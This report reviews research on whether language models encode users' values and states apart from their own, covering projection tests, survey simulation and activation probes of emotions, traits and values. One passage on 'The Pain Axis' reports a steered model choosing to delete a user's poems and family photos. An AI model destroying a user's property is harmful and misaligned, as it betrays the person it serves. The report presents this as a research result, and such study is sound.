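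Thirteen of the 20 participants were convinced by the end that AI can understand human values, but only seven agreed that it can have them. In a blind comparison, 15 preferred the chart from their own questionnaire to the one the AI had inferred. The interviews also show why being convinced is poor evidence of accuracy. One man had rated his country's security at 5 out of 6, but the system gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up. After reading the explanation, he said the system was right and that he just didn't think about security. Yun and colleagues count this as automation bias, in which people defer to a machine's judgement, and they distinguish perceived alignment from actual alignment.

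### One instance reading another

In *How Well Can a Large Language Model Infer the Value Representations Expressed*, one instance of a model writes a description that expresses a given value within one of four kinds of relationship, such as sharing in a close community or trading in a market. Another instance of the same model reads the description and names the value. Models from the Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral families mostly recognised the values. They had most trouble with self-enhancement, the pursuit of one's own success or power, especially in a close community. This resembles the pattern in *PACIFIC*, since ambition among people who are supposed to share is also unflattering.

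High accuracy is encouraging, but using the same model to write and read the descriptions makes the task easier. If the model associated loyalty with an odd phrase, the first instance would write it and the second would recognise it, although a human reader might not. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that evidence from one instance helped an observer predict another, which suggests that instances of one model tend to have similar beliefs. To separate knowledge of human values from conventions specific to the model, researchers would need people, or a different model, to write or read the descriptions.

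### Do forecasts lean towards the model's own answers?

People tend to overestimate how many others share their choices, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. In the original 1977 experiments, 504 Stanford students made a choice and estimated how many of their peers would do the same. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reconstructs these experiments for use with models. Some tilt toward one's own choice is reasonable in such estimates, because that choice is evidence about what people choose.

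How far people's predictions of others lean toward their own choices depends on the task. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), 300 people made decisions about matters such as risk and sharing money, and forecast what others would do. When one person's own choice was one unit higher than another's, their forecast was 0.22 to 0.59 units higher, depending on the problem. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), in which 73 people alternated between choosing for themselves and predicting somebody else's choices, found no significant correlation between their own choices and their predictions. These participants were learning the other person's values as they went, so they may have had less need to rely on their own.

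*People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) tested four models of the time on the 1977 stories. In one story, a class votes on whether to write term papers alone or in groups. The models played 40 student characters, but their choices hardly varied (GPT-4 chose to work alone for all 40), so the researchers told them which option they had picked. Claude 3 Opus estimated that 60% of people would work alone when told it had chosen to work alone, and 40% when told it had chosen the group. GPT-4's estimate barely changed on this story. Each model showed the effect in three of the four stories, generally more weakly than people do.

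These results show that a model's forecast of what others will choose can depend on the choice attributed to the model. They are weaker evidence about the model's own dispositions, because in the main experiment the researchers supplied the choice and the model played a student. A model that imitates students well should also imitate their false consensus. However, Choi and colleagues report that the effect also appeared when models chose freely and their choices were mixed, which makes the result somewhat more relevant to the models' own dispositions.

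A direct test of projection needs the model's own answers to each question, its forecast of people's answers, and the answers people actually give. Suppose 60% of people favour a policy, the model favours it in 90% of its own answers, and it forecasts that 70% of people do. The forecast is a third of the way from the true figure to the model's own, since (70 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 1/3. A single question proves little, but over many questions, projection should make forecasts too high where the model favours a policy more often than people do and too low where it favours one less often.

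There is a trap in this calculation. A model that forecast 50% for everything would be too high on unpopular policies and too low on popular ones. If its own opinions were also lukewarm, its errors would appear to follow its opinions even though it had ignored them. A better method is to fit

forecast = a + b × (people's answer) + c × (model's own answer)

and look at c, which measures how far forecasts follow the model's own answers among questions on which people's answers are the same. Flat forecasts can also look like knowledge. In Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, the forecasts that OLMo-3.1-32B wrote when the prompt named no country fitted Mongolia better than all but one of 66 countries and regions. The reason was that Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options.

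### How far models' answers are from people's

This test is most informative on questions where a model's own answers differ from people's, and there seem to be many of these. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. They converted the results, and about 95,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey, into scores on ten basic values. The two most different national groups were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even the closest country. About 92% of the gap between models and people came from differences in average values, and the rest from differences in spread. The larger closed models were mostly closest to a group, making up a tenth of respondents, that scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

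The model in Yun and colleagues' study overestimated how much participants valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Projection would produce this pattern if the model's own answers resembled those of the models in Zhang and colleagues' study. But the participants, who were about 23 and chatting with a friendly bot, may have talked more about their plans than about customs, in which case the error came from the conversations.

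Survey answers are also a doubtful measure of a model's dispositions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that models' ratings of their own traits were inconsistently related to their behaviour in described situations. For several traits, higher self-ratings went with lower behavioural scores. A study of projection would therefore do better to measure a model's dispositions by its choices than by its self-descriptions.

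### What the forecasts look like

Models can forecast people's judgments well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that they are better than individual people at judging what others consider appropriate. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), the study closest to the three-number test, asked each model whether it agreed with a statement and whether most people would, and compared the results with human ratings. The models gave the same answer to both questions about 90% of the time. Perfect forecasts would produce this overlap if the models agreed with the human majority on 90% of the statements. If they agreed with the majority much less often, the overlap would suggest that they were projecting their own views onto most people. The overlap alone can't distinguish these cases,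 so the most informative statements are those on which a model and most people disagree.

Liu and colleagues compared two ways of using a model to estimate a group's opinions. In the first, the model answered survey questions as a typical member of the group, and they recorded the probability it gave each option. In the second, it wrote down what percentage of the group would choose each option. Averaged over three models, the two methods gave different most likely answers on 37% of World Values Survey questions. The written percentages matched people's answers better, scoring 0.84 to 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the role-played answers. They better captured how people's answers were spread across the options, while the role-played answers put most of the probability on one or two. Both methods came about equally close to the group's most common answer.

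If a model could forecast only by checking what it would say itself, the two methods should agree more often than they did. In the first method the model answered in a role rather than as the Assistant, but the methods still differed on 32% to 44% of questions when the prompt named no group. Some of the disagreement may come only from the change of format, since giving a letter and listing percentages are different tasks, but a written forecast is evidently more than a copy of the model's direct answer.

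*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) offers a more suggestive sign of projection. It used models in place of human judges to rate personalised replies. Some replies explicitly mentioned the user's attributes ("Given your interest in machine learning..."), which people can find robotic or intrusive. Models that did this more in their own writing also rated such replies higher (rank correlation 0.90, p = 0.04), so each model's estimate of what users would like seems to follow its own habits. But a p-value that high for so strong a correlation implies only about five models, and a model may have rated the replies by its own standard of good writing instead of predicting how users would react.

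### When models play survey respondents

Researchers also have models answer surveys as if they were people with given backgrounds. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared such answers with real people's answers on ten questions. The table gives the shift for six of the questions, in standard deviations of the human answers.

| Attitude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in politics | +0.79 | +0.64 |
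| Support for reducing income differences | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| Worry about climate change | +0.43 | +0.14 |
| Belief that people try to be helpful | +0.51 | +1.02 |
| Belief that most people can be trusted | −0.56 | +0.49 |
| Belief that immigrants make the country better | −0.27 | +0.73 |

On eight of the ten questions, both models erred in the same direction. A shared cause would explain this, such as training text written by people who follow politics more closely than most. On trust and immigration, the models erred in opposite directions, so part of the cause must differ between them. Their own opinions are one possible cause, but to check this a researcher would need to ask each model what it would answer for itself.

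Other errors look more like stereotypes. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), 32% of simulated Koreans aged 60 and over chose one option on a question about environmental measures, compared with 53% of real people that age. The real share was higher than among people in their twenties. In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026), the model predicted that 19.7% of women who reported traditional values would give an answer stressing similarity on a question about the workplace, but 62.4% did. These forecasts exaggerated what supposedly sets a group apart, much as the miso soup experiment found for individual users. A model that projected its own opinions would instead make different groups look more like itself and therefore more like each other.

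Social approval is another explanation. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) compared simulated respondents with a 2020 US election survey. On questions about topics such as drug addiction and racial diversity, nearly all of GPT-4.1-mini's simulated respondents gave the socially desirable answer, while real people were divided. A model that favours that answer itself would produce this result by projecting its preference onto the respondents. A model with no opinion would also produce it if it had learned what people say in public and predicted the same answers in a survey.

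### Why a matching answer proves little

*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) notes that research on simulated respondents measures whether their answers match people's but does not establish what causes a mismatch. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to detect projection, in which a model attributes its own values to others, because several aspects of training influence both the model's own answers and its forecasts of other people's.

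The most obvious of these is human approval. Developers train assistants to give answers that people rate highly, so an assistant's preferences may come to resemble those of the people it later forecasts. Its forecast would then be close to its own answer even if it worked out the two separately. If the raters were more liberal or better educated than the general population, both could also differ from the population's views in the same direction. In the fitted equation, c would then be positive without any projection.

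A model's knowledge of people in general may also shape what it reports about itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models the same questions about themselves and about a generic agent, and found that their self-reports were largely generic. Their answers about the generic agent predicted their own behaviour at least as accurately as their answers about themselves. On six evaluations of harmful behaviour, models put their own rates 0.15 lower than the generic agent's, so asking about the model itself mainly added a favourable bias. If models mostly answer questions about themselves by describing a generic agent, a match between their answers about themselves and about other people is not evidence that they projected their own preferences onto those people.

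A shared error need not mean a shared representation either. Two separate representations, one of the model's own position and one of public opinion, would both be skewed if the model learned them from the same skewed text. Matching answers can also have different origins. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and Machidon, 2026) collected moral judgements on 500 cases, and the reasons for them, from people and models. The models' verdicts often agreed with the majority of people, but their reasons differed systematically. Different answers do not prove separate representations, because a single code for a value, with a marker for whose value it is, could produce one answer for the model and another for the public.

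An experiment could remove much of this ambiguity by changing only the model's own preference. A developer might train a model to prefer working alone, without giving it new information about people, and then ask it how many students would choose a group project. If its forecast changed along with its preference, the shared history of the two could not explain the change.

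## Are the user's states and the assistant's states encoded differently?

A model's answers rarely show whether it works out a person's values separately from its own, so the next step is to examine its activations. The closest research is about beliefs, emotions and character traits rather than values. Researchers use texts in which two parties have different states, then compare how the model encodes each party's state.

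### What a barista believes about the milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for separate representations of beliefs in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They used short stories written to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement, either that the pitcher contains almond milk or that it contains oat milk. The four resulting cases cover every combination of whether the statement is true and whether Noor believes it.

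They then trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. One set was trained to predict whether Noor believed the statement, and the other whether an all-knowing observer (the "oracle") would believe it. Many heads in most layers encoded the oracle's view. For Noor's view, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

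Zhu and colleagues tested whether Mistral used these directions by adding them to its activations while it answered questions about the characters' beliefs. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Direction added | Character sees the change | Character misses the change | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
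| Away from "the oracle believes this" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Towards "the character believes this and the oracle does not" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Without steering, Mistral mostly answered as if the character knew everything that had happened. Steering along the direction for the character's belief alone did not correct this, although a probe could read that belief. Steering along the direction that contrasted the character's view with an all-knowing one doubled accuracy on stories where the character missed the change. This direction also helped on other tasks, such as predicting what a character would do next, where it raised accuracy on the same kind of story from 0.30 to 0.40.

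Steering may have produced some of this effect by making the model favour the false answer regardless of what the character saw. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, steering raised accuracy from 0.47 to 0.74 when the character missed the change and lowered it from 0.73 to 0.63 when the character saw it. The share of stories for which DeepSeek got both versions right rose only from 0.37 to 0.38. Mistral's share nearly doubled, which a bias towards one answer would not easily explain.

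The oracle's view in these stories is whatever is true in them, and the model is not a character. Zhu and colleagues treat that view as the model's own belief, but their experiment is better evidence that a model can separate the facts of a story from one person's mistaken view of them. This ability is useful in an assistant, and larger models already had more of it (GPT-4 got 98% of the false-belief questions right). The finding is harder to apply to values, because a story can establish what is in the pitcher but not whether honesty matters more than tact. To compare a person's values with the model's, researchers need texts in which the model is one of the parties.

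### Two speakers with different emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used conversations between a human and an AI assistant. They work at Anthropic and studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first had the model write stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories about it, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed components that vary strongly in unemotional text. The result is an emotion vector, a direction in the model's activations for an emotion such as "afraid" or "proud".

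These vectors came from stories about invented people, but they also affect what the Assistant chooses. When the researchers added the "blissful" vector on the words describing an activity, the model picked that activity over others more often, and when they added the "hostile" vector, it picked the activity less often. They stress that none of this implies the model feels anything.

A first test used eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would express. In one, the user says he has put his whole retirement savings into a cryptocurrency on a colleague's advice. Sofroniew and colleagues measured how active the emotion vectors were at the full stop near the end of the user's message and again at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply. The two sets of measurements had a correlation of only 0.11. Measurements from the first 20 tokens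 of the model's reply correlated at 0.59 with those from the end of the user's message and at 0.87 with those from the colon. By the colon, therefore, the vectors mostly reflect the emotion the reply will express rather than the user's. The "loving" vector rose at the colon for all eight messages, whatever emotion the user had expressed.

The correlations come from only eight messages, and the switch is less clean than they suggest. In another test, a user reports feeling great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, and asks for more. Even on the user's own words, the "terrified" vector was more active than it was for a safe dose. The user is not terrified, so a reading on the user's turn can reflect the situation rather than the user's mood.

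In the central experiment, the researchers had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant. They assigned each a separate emotion at random, so an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. They then fitted probes for the human's emotion and for the assistant's emotion, training each kind separately on the human's words and on the assistant's words, which gave four kinds in total.

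| | On the human's turn | On the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| The human's emotion | Present-speaker direction | Other-speaker direction |
| The assistant's emotion | Other-speaker direction | Present-speaker direction |

The two probes on each diagonal of this table are very similar. The direction for the human's anger on the human's turn is nearly the same as the direction for the assistant's anger on the assistant's turn. The direction for the human's anger on the assistant's turn also nearly matches the one for the assistant's anger on the human's turn. But the present-speaker directions are nearly at right angles to the other-speaker directions. A right angle alone is weak evidence. The agreement along the diagonals is stronger evidence, because probes fitted on different words, for different characters, would not arrive at almost the same direction by chance.

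Sofroniew and colleagues found no significant representation specific to the human or to the assistant. They got directions very similar to the originals when they repeated the analysis with the labels "Person 1" and "Person 2", and again when they presented the dialogue as a story the Assistant was telling at a user's request. In the story version, the Assistant produces every word, so "present speaker" must mean the character speaking the line.

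### Separation by role and by identity

These results distinguish two ways a model can represent the parties' states separately. It separates them by role if its code for a state depends on what a party is doing at that moment, such as speaking or listening. It separates them by identity if the code is specific to one party, such as this user or the Assistant, and stays the same for that party when the turn changes.

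Suppose the user is angry, the Assistant is calm, and a researcher applies a probe for anger, trained on users' turns, to the Assistant's turn. If the model separates emotions by identity, the probe should still detect anger, because the user is still angry. If the model separates them by role, the probe should not detect anger, because it tracks the emotion of whoever is speaking. In Sonnet 4.5, the directions for emotions are separated by role.

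This complicates the two-number network from the start of the report. In arrangement (a), each party had its own number, while in (b) one number recorded the value and another recorded its owner. A researcher who compares the user's emotion on the user's turn with the Assistant's emotion on the Assistant's turn finds one shared direction, as in (b), but reading both emotions on the Assistant's turn reveals two directions at right angles, as in (a). Both findings are correct because the model represents the present speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's, and the user and the Assistant swap those roles when the turn changes.

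Sofroniew and colleagues think the other-speaker directions represent both the other speaker's state and something of how the present speaker might react to it. On the Assistant's turn, the representation of "the other person is furious" would then partly represent how to answer a furious person. If values worked the same way, a representation of what the user wants could already contain some of the Assistant's response to it, and a researcher could not alter one without affecting the other.

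### The search for a lasting emotional state

A state that belonged to one character should persist when that character talks about something else. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such a state with a more varied set of dialogues. Each dialogue began by describing a character's emotion, and the character then expressed it, hid it, discussed a neutral topic, wrote a story or talked about other people. They trained a single probe on all the dialogues to identify which of 15 emotions the character had.

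On held-out dialogues, the probe was right 71% of the time when the character expressed the emotion and 76% when the character hid it. Its lowest accuracy was 39%, for neutral topics, while guessing would give about 7%. But when the researchers ran the probe over a large collection of ordinary documents, its readings were very low, and the highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotion. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. Garg found a similar problem with demographic probes.

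The model may still keep track of how its characters feel, despite the failed search. The state might have a form that a linear probe can't read. The information might also stay on the earlier words until the model retrieves it, since attention lets every new token draw on the ones before it. Another test fits this second explanation. The researchers gave the model 16 texts of the form "Person A is calm but Person B is angry", followed by a sentence that mentioned both people again. When a word such as "her" referred back to one of them, the representation of that person's emotion was weak in the early layers and grew stronger in the later ones, while that of the other person's emotion stayed weak.

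An Assistant that works this way could be consistently calm without staying in a calm state throughout the conversation. Training might have made it reliably become calm at the start of each of its turns, whatever the user has said. The rise of the "loving" vector at the colon in all eight conversations looks like a small example. Such a disposition would be stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and a probe for a constant signal in the activations would not detect it.

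### Slots for the current and the previous character

*Slot Machines* found a similar arrangement with character traits, mainly in Qwen3-32B. Bogdan and Lindsey wrote 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters, with four sentences and one of 15 traits, such as patient or ambitious, for each character. They wanted to find out how many codes the model has for a trait without deciding in advance where each code applies, so their multi-slot probe learns several codes at once and a rule for choosing between them.

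Each code, or slot, is an ordinary linear classifier that turns an activation into a score for each trait. Each character also has a router, which looks at the same activation and decides how much to trust each slot for that character. The prediction for character e from an activation h is

scores = α₁(W₁ᵀh) + α₂(W₂ᵀh) + … , with the weights α = softmax(Rₑᵀh)

where W₁ and W₂ are the slots' classifiers and Rₑ is the router for that character. Softmax converts the router's outputs into positive weights that add up to 1, and a second softmax converts the trait scores into probabilities. On the words about Bob, who comes after Alice, Bob's router might pick one slot and Alice's router another.

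Averaged over all characters and positions, the probe identified the correct trait 29.7% of the time with one slot, compared with 6.7% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 47.0% with two slots and 56.3% with four. The routers learned to use one slot for the character being described and another for the character described just before, although nobody had specified this division. These current-entity and prior-entity slots are the two nearly unrelated codes mentioned earlier, whose weights correlate at 0.11.

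The two studies differ in how similar they found the two codes' internal layouts to be. In Sonnet 4.5, present-speaker and other-speaker emotions have much the same layout, with fear near anxiety and far from joy in both. Bogdan and Lindsey compared the layout of traits in their two slots and found a correlation of only 0.34. The gap could be due to the different model, the different kind of state, or the choice of traits. The researchers picked traits that were distinct from one another, which leaves less structure for the two slots to share. If the layouts for values differed this much, a model might group honesty with loyalty when it represents a speaker but not when it represents the other party.

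Bogdan and Lindsey also had the user and the assistant take turns describing characters. The current and prior slots appeared again, and a further slot carried characters that the current speaker had introduced earlier. It held the user's characters on the user's turns and the assistant's on the assistant's turns, so the encoding again depended on a character's relation to the current speaker. The only difference between the two sides was that the user's characters remained readable for somewhat longer.

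In the last version of the experiment, the user and the assistant each described themselves once, in sentences such as "I wake at dawn without alarms". The model encoded these self-descriptions much as it encoded descriptions of third parties. No special treatment appeared in Llama-3.3-70B or the larger Qwen3-235B either. This is good evidence that the word "I" does not by itself make a model encode a trait separately. It is weaker evidence about the Assistant's real dispositions, because the self-descriptions came from the same pool as the other descriptions and were simply written as the assistant's lines. A model might encode "I wake at dawn" the same way as everything else it has read and still have a separate mechanism for the tendencies it acquired in post-training.

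### Information the model holds but does not use

When a text says "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", a probe can read Alice's height from the prior-entity slot in the activations on the words about Bob. Bogdan and Lindsey then tested whether the model also reads her height from that slot, by copying activations from one version of a text into another.

The model was first asked whether anyone in the list was tall. Alice was tall in one version and funny in the other. Copying the activations on Alice's own words from the "tall" version into the "funny" one pushed the answer towards yes. Copying the activations on Bob's words, which also carried Alice's trait, had almost no effect. The result was the same when the model was asked to name the tall character. For both questions, the model relied on the information at Alice's own words rather than the duplicate at Bob's.

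The model does use the copy to relate two characters, though not to recall a fact about one of them. Altering the copy changed the model's answer when it was asked who came after Alice, because the model identifies Bob partly by the information about Alice copied onto the words about him. Adding the representation of "the previous character is uncool" to the words about a cool character also made the model more likely to say that neighbouring characters had opposite traits.

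The same could be true of a user's values. Suppose the woman planning her father's funeral writes that she wants a plain coffin, and a researcher finds this wish encoded on the words of the Assistant's reply, erases it there, and asks the model what she wants. The model may still answer correctly because it can use her original message. The erased copy might nevertheless have governed how the reply fitted her wishes, so a correct answer doesn't show that the probe found nothing. The probe's accuracy also doesn't show that the model relies on this copy whenever it processes information about her. An experiment has to alter the representation in each place it appears and measure more than one kind of behaviour.

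### Harm to the model and suffering in the user

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), however, seems to suggest that the user's states and the assistant's are encoded differently. It reports a direction in models' activations that responds to harm aimed at the model but not to suffering in the user. The study covered 25 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, some before post-training and some after. The direction is the average activation over sentences about pain minus the average over similar sentences about things such as fear, disgust or the feel of a heavy blanket. Pain here includes grief, humiliation and repeated failure, as well as physical injury.

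They then wrote 420 short conversations. In some, the user insults, threatens or gaslights the model; in others, the user describes their own grief, abuse or illness; the rest are neutral. They read the activation where the model is about to reply and put the readings on a common scale, where zero is each model's average over all the conversations and one unit is a standard deviation. The readings averaged +0.43 for harm to the model, −0.60 for the user's suffering and −0.35 for the neutral conversations. In all 25 models, they were higher for harm to the model than for the user's suffering. Directions for fear and negative emotion, built in the same way, gave slightly higher readings for the user's suffering.

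The two sets of conversations differ in content as well as in who is harmed, since one contains insults and the other contains bereavements. Tagliabue and colleagues checked for this in several ways. A pain direction made from static word embeddings, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context, produced a gap between −0.44 and +0.30 instead of +1.03, so vocabulary alone does not explain it. Kind remarks addressed to the model scored −0.03, so being addressed as "you" is not enough to produce the high readings. They also rewrote 60 of the hostile conversations so that the users aimed the same words at themselves ("I'm an idiot" for "You're an idiot"). The readings then rose only about half as far above those for the neutral conversations. The target of an insult therefore matters, but a good part of the reading comes from the kind of thing said.

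These results could reflect either the model itself or the position it occupies, because in every conversation the target of the harm was also the next to speak. The researchers therefore swapped the roles. They rewrote the conversations that made sense only for an AI, then had the assistant say every line and measured the activation where the user was about to reply. Harm to the user now scored +0.46 and the assistant's own suffering −0.52. The gap was 0.98, compared with 1.07 before the swap, and still had the same sign in all 25 models.

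In the readings before rescaling, the median gap after the swap was 0.77 of its former size. The gap along random directions shrank more, to 0.64, so the loss may only reflect how much the swap changed the activations in general, rather than something special about the Assistant. The 0.64 figure is unstable, though, because the gaps along random directions were small to begin with.

The researchers also removed the user and assistant labels and gave the second speaker one of nine identities, including Marie Curie, a talking dog and a teapot. The gap stayed the same or grew slightly. When they presented each line as dialogue in a book that the user was writing, so that the model was no longer the target, the raw gap fell to 22% of its former size. Identity may have mattered only for harms specific to an AI, such as threats of shutdown. These scored about 0.09 lower when the second speaker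 was a human or an object than when it had the model's own name, but the drop appeared in only 16 of the 25 models.

Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that their results are consistent with a direction that represents whoever is about to reply, but do not establish that one exists. The single line "I am a teapot" may not change how a model represents itself. Instruction-tuned models often stepped out of character, and models without post-training tended to repeat the line in a loop. If the line left a model's self-representation unchanged, that representation would have produced the same readings as a direction for the reply position.

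The reply position fits the whole pattern well, including the fear readings. People are likely to answer an insult as if hurt, but to answer news of a broken arm with alarm or concern rather than as if in pain. If each direction tracks the emotion that suits the next reply, the pain reading should rise after insults and the fear reading after news of the user's suffering. Similarly, the "terrified" vector in Sonnet 4.5 was especially high at the colon before the Assistant's reply about the Tylenol. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest instead that fear rises because the model recognises the user's distress. Both explanations could be true, and we can't distinguish them using only readings taken where a reply begins.

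There is also little evidence that the pain direction affects behavior when it is activated without steering. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B to stop denying that it had feelings, then offered it one button that deleted the user's poems and family photos and another that did nothing. With the pain direction added, it chose deletion 75% of the time, compared with 13% for a random direction and never without steering. Without steering, it also chose deletion in none of 560 trials following 140 conversations in which users insulted, gaslit or dismissed it, although such conversations increase activation along the pain direction. The difference could arise because the steering was strong or because the option was extreme. The direction might still have a smaller effect on tone or effort, but the steering result alone doesn't show what it does in ordinary conversations.

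### How far a separation by role would serve an assistant

In a conversation between one user and one assistant, encoding states by role (present speaker or other speaker) would mostly have the same effect as encoding them by identity (user or assistant). Whenever the Assistant writes in its own voice, it is the present speaker and the user is the other speaker, so the model has distinct codes for the two.

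The two kinds of separation differ when the Assistant writes in somebody else's voice. Suppose the woman asks it to draft the eulogy she will give for her father. The Assistant produces the text, but the daughter is its speaker. When Sofroniew and colleagues presented dialogues as stories told by the Assistant, the present-speaker directions still tracked whichever character was speaking, so here they would presumably represent the daughter's grief. If values were encoded the same way, the directions that normally represent the Assistant's values would represent hers instead. The Assistant would still have to refuse if she asked for a false accusation against her brother, so it would need another source for its own values. It might use earlier text, or a part of the model that these probes do not read. Experiments on personas can test whether a model's preferences do change with the character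 it plays.

Conversations with several people are also difficult, because a single code for "the other speaker" can't represent two people's conflicting wishes at once. Bogdan and Lindsey found that Qwen3-32B encoded the current and previous characters well, but most earlier characters only weakly. An assistant with two users would therefore depend on looking back at what each had written.

A code shared by role also has the same weakness as arrangement (b) under further training. Training the Assistant to be calmer might affect how the model reads an angry user or writes an angry character. This would depend on whether training changed the directions or only how they become active for the Assistant, and none of these experiments compared the two.

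### What a matching experiment on values would need

The evidence so far concerns states that differ from values in important ways. An emotion can pass within a turn, so a model may not need to carry it into the next. A belief about milk is right or wrong, but two people can hold different values without either being mistaken. The traits in *Slot Machines* came from explicit descriptions of characters, whereas a value shows in choices across many situations, often when nobody has mentioned it. A model might encode lasting values by identity even though it encodes passing emotions by role.

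An experiment on values could start from the dialogues of Sofroniew and colleagues. A researcher would assign each speaker a value independently, such as honesty or loyalty, and have both speakers reveal their values through their choices rather than through words like "honest". A words-only classifier should do no better than chance at identifying the values. Style would also have to vary independently of values, because models readily follow style in the *Deep Value Benchmark*. The researcher would then fit the same four kinds of probe and compare their directions. Comparing two copies of each probe, fitted on separate halves of the dialogues, would show how much of any difference is noise.

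Several further conditions would separate speaking role from identity. In one, the Assistant drafts a letter in the user's voice. In another, a third person, whose values differ from the user's, joins the conversation. A representation of the user's states should track the user in both conditions, while a representation of the current speaker's states should track whoever's voice the text is in.

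Scripted dialogues have a limit, though, because a value that a script assigns to an assistant is not a disposition of the model. To vary the disposition itself, a researcher could train two copies of a model, one to put honesty before tact and the other to put tact before honesty, and test each with users who hold either priority. If the copies make different choices and their activations just before they reply also differ along the present-speaker direction for honesty, their dispositions would appear to be encoded in the same way as any speaker's values. If their choices differ but their activations along this direction do not, the disposition must affect their choices through something else, which experiments on scripted characters would have missed.

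The last step is to intervene on the model's representation of the user's value, as the test of causal roles requires. The researcher would alter it at both the user's words and the Assistant's, because *Slot Machines* shows that a model may ignore one copy and use another. The researcher would also apply equally strong changes in random directions, to measure how much any disturbance affects the model's predictions, its help and its own choices.

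## Does a model use the same internal directions to understand a value and to act on it?

The experiments on beliefs, emotions and character traits do not show how models encode values. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared the values a model expresses without being asked with those it expresses when instructed to. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, learned directions from abstract descriptions of values and tested whether the same directions affect decisions. If a model uses the same direction to recognise a value and to act on it, it needs something else, such as an owner marker, to keep its representation of a person's values from driving its own behaviour.

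### Schwartz's ten values

Han and colleagues used a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who argued in 1992 that ten broad values occur across cultures.

| Value | What someone who holds it cares about |
|---|---|
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to them |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social norms |
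| Tradition | The customs of their culture or religion |
| Security | Safety and stability |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards |
| Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and choice |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |

Schwartz arranged the values in a circle. Neighbours such as benevolence and universalism tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as benevolence and achievement, tend to conflict. Researchers can use this layout to check any directions they find in a model, because directions that capture the meaning of the values should have a similar layout.

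### Building a value vector

Han and colleagues collected 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, all relevant to Schwartz's values. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. Each model answered first without a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer can place before a conversation), then with one that assigned it a value, such as "You value Stimulation", and defined that value. The researchers combined five templates with 100 wordings of each definition so that the results would depend less on any one phrasing.

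GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. It agreed with human annotators 91.5% of the time on a sample of 300. For each answer r, the researchers averaged the activations at a given layer over all the answer's tokens, which gives a single list of numbers, ā(r). A value vector is the difference between two averages of these lists:

v = (mean of ā(r) over answers that express the value) − (mean of ā(r) over answers that do not)

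Han and colleagues calculated a vector for each value at every layer, separately for the unprompted and prompted conditions. They call the unprompted values "intrinsic" and take them to be the model's own.

The paper's examples suggest that an unprompted vector may reflect the subject of the conversation as well as the model's disposition. One answer that expresses the value of achievement responds to "How can I increase my salary?" and recommends negotiating and seeking promotion. One that doesn't express it recommends rest and self-compassion to someone who wants to stop measuring their worth by their productivity. Much of the difference comes from the questions, since even an assistant with no interest in achievement would give career advice to someone who wants a raise.

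### What the two vectors share

To find what is specific to each vector, Han and colleagues removed the part that it shares with the other. For an unprompted vector u and a prompted vector p, the remainder of u is

u − [(u · p) / (p · p)] p

where u · p means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. Suppose u is (4, 3) and p is (5, 0). Then u · p is 20 and p · p is 25, so the shared part is 0.8 × (5, 0) = (4, 0), and the unprompted remainder is (0, 3). Swapping the vectors gives a prompted remainder of (5, 0) − 0.8 × (4, 3) = (1.8, −2.4).

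Both original vectors have a length of 5, and both remainders have a length of 3, so 60% of each vector's length remains after the shared part is removed, even though the cosine between the originals is high, at 0.8. Two value vectors can therefore be quite similar and still have large components that do different things.

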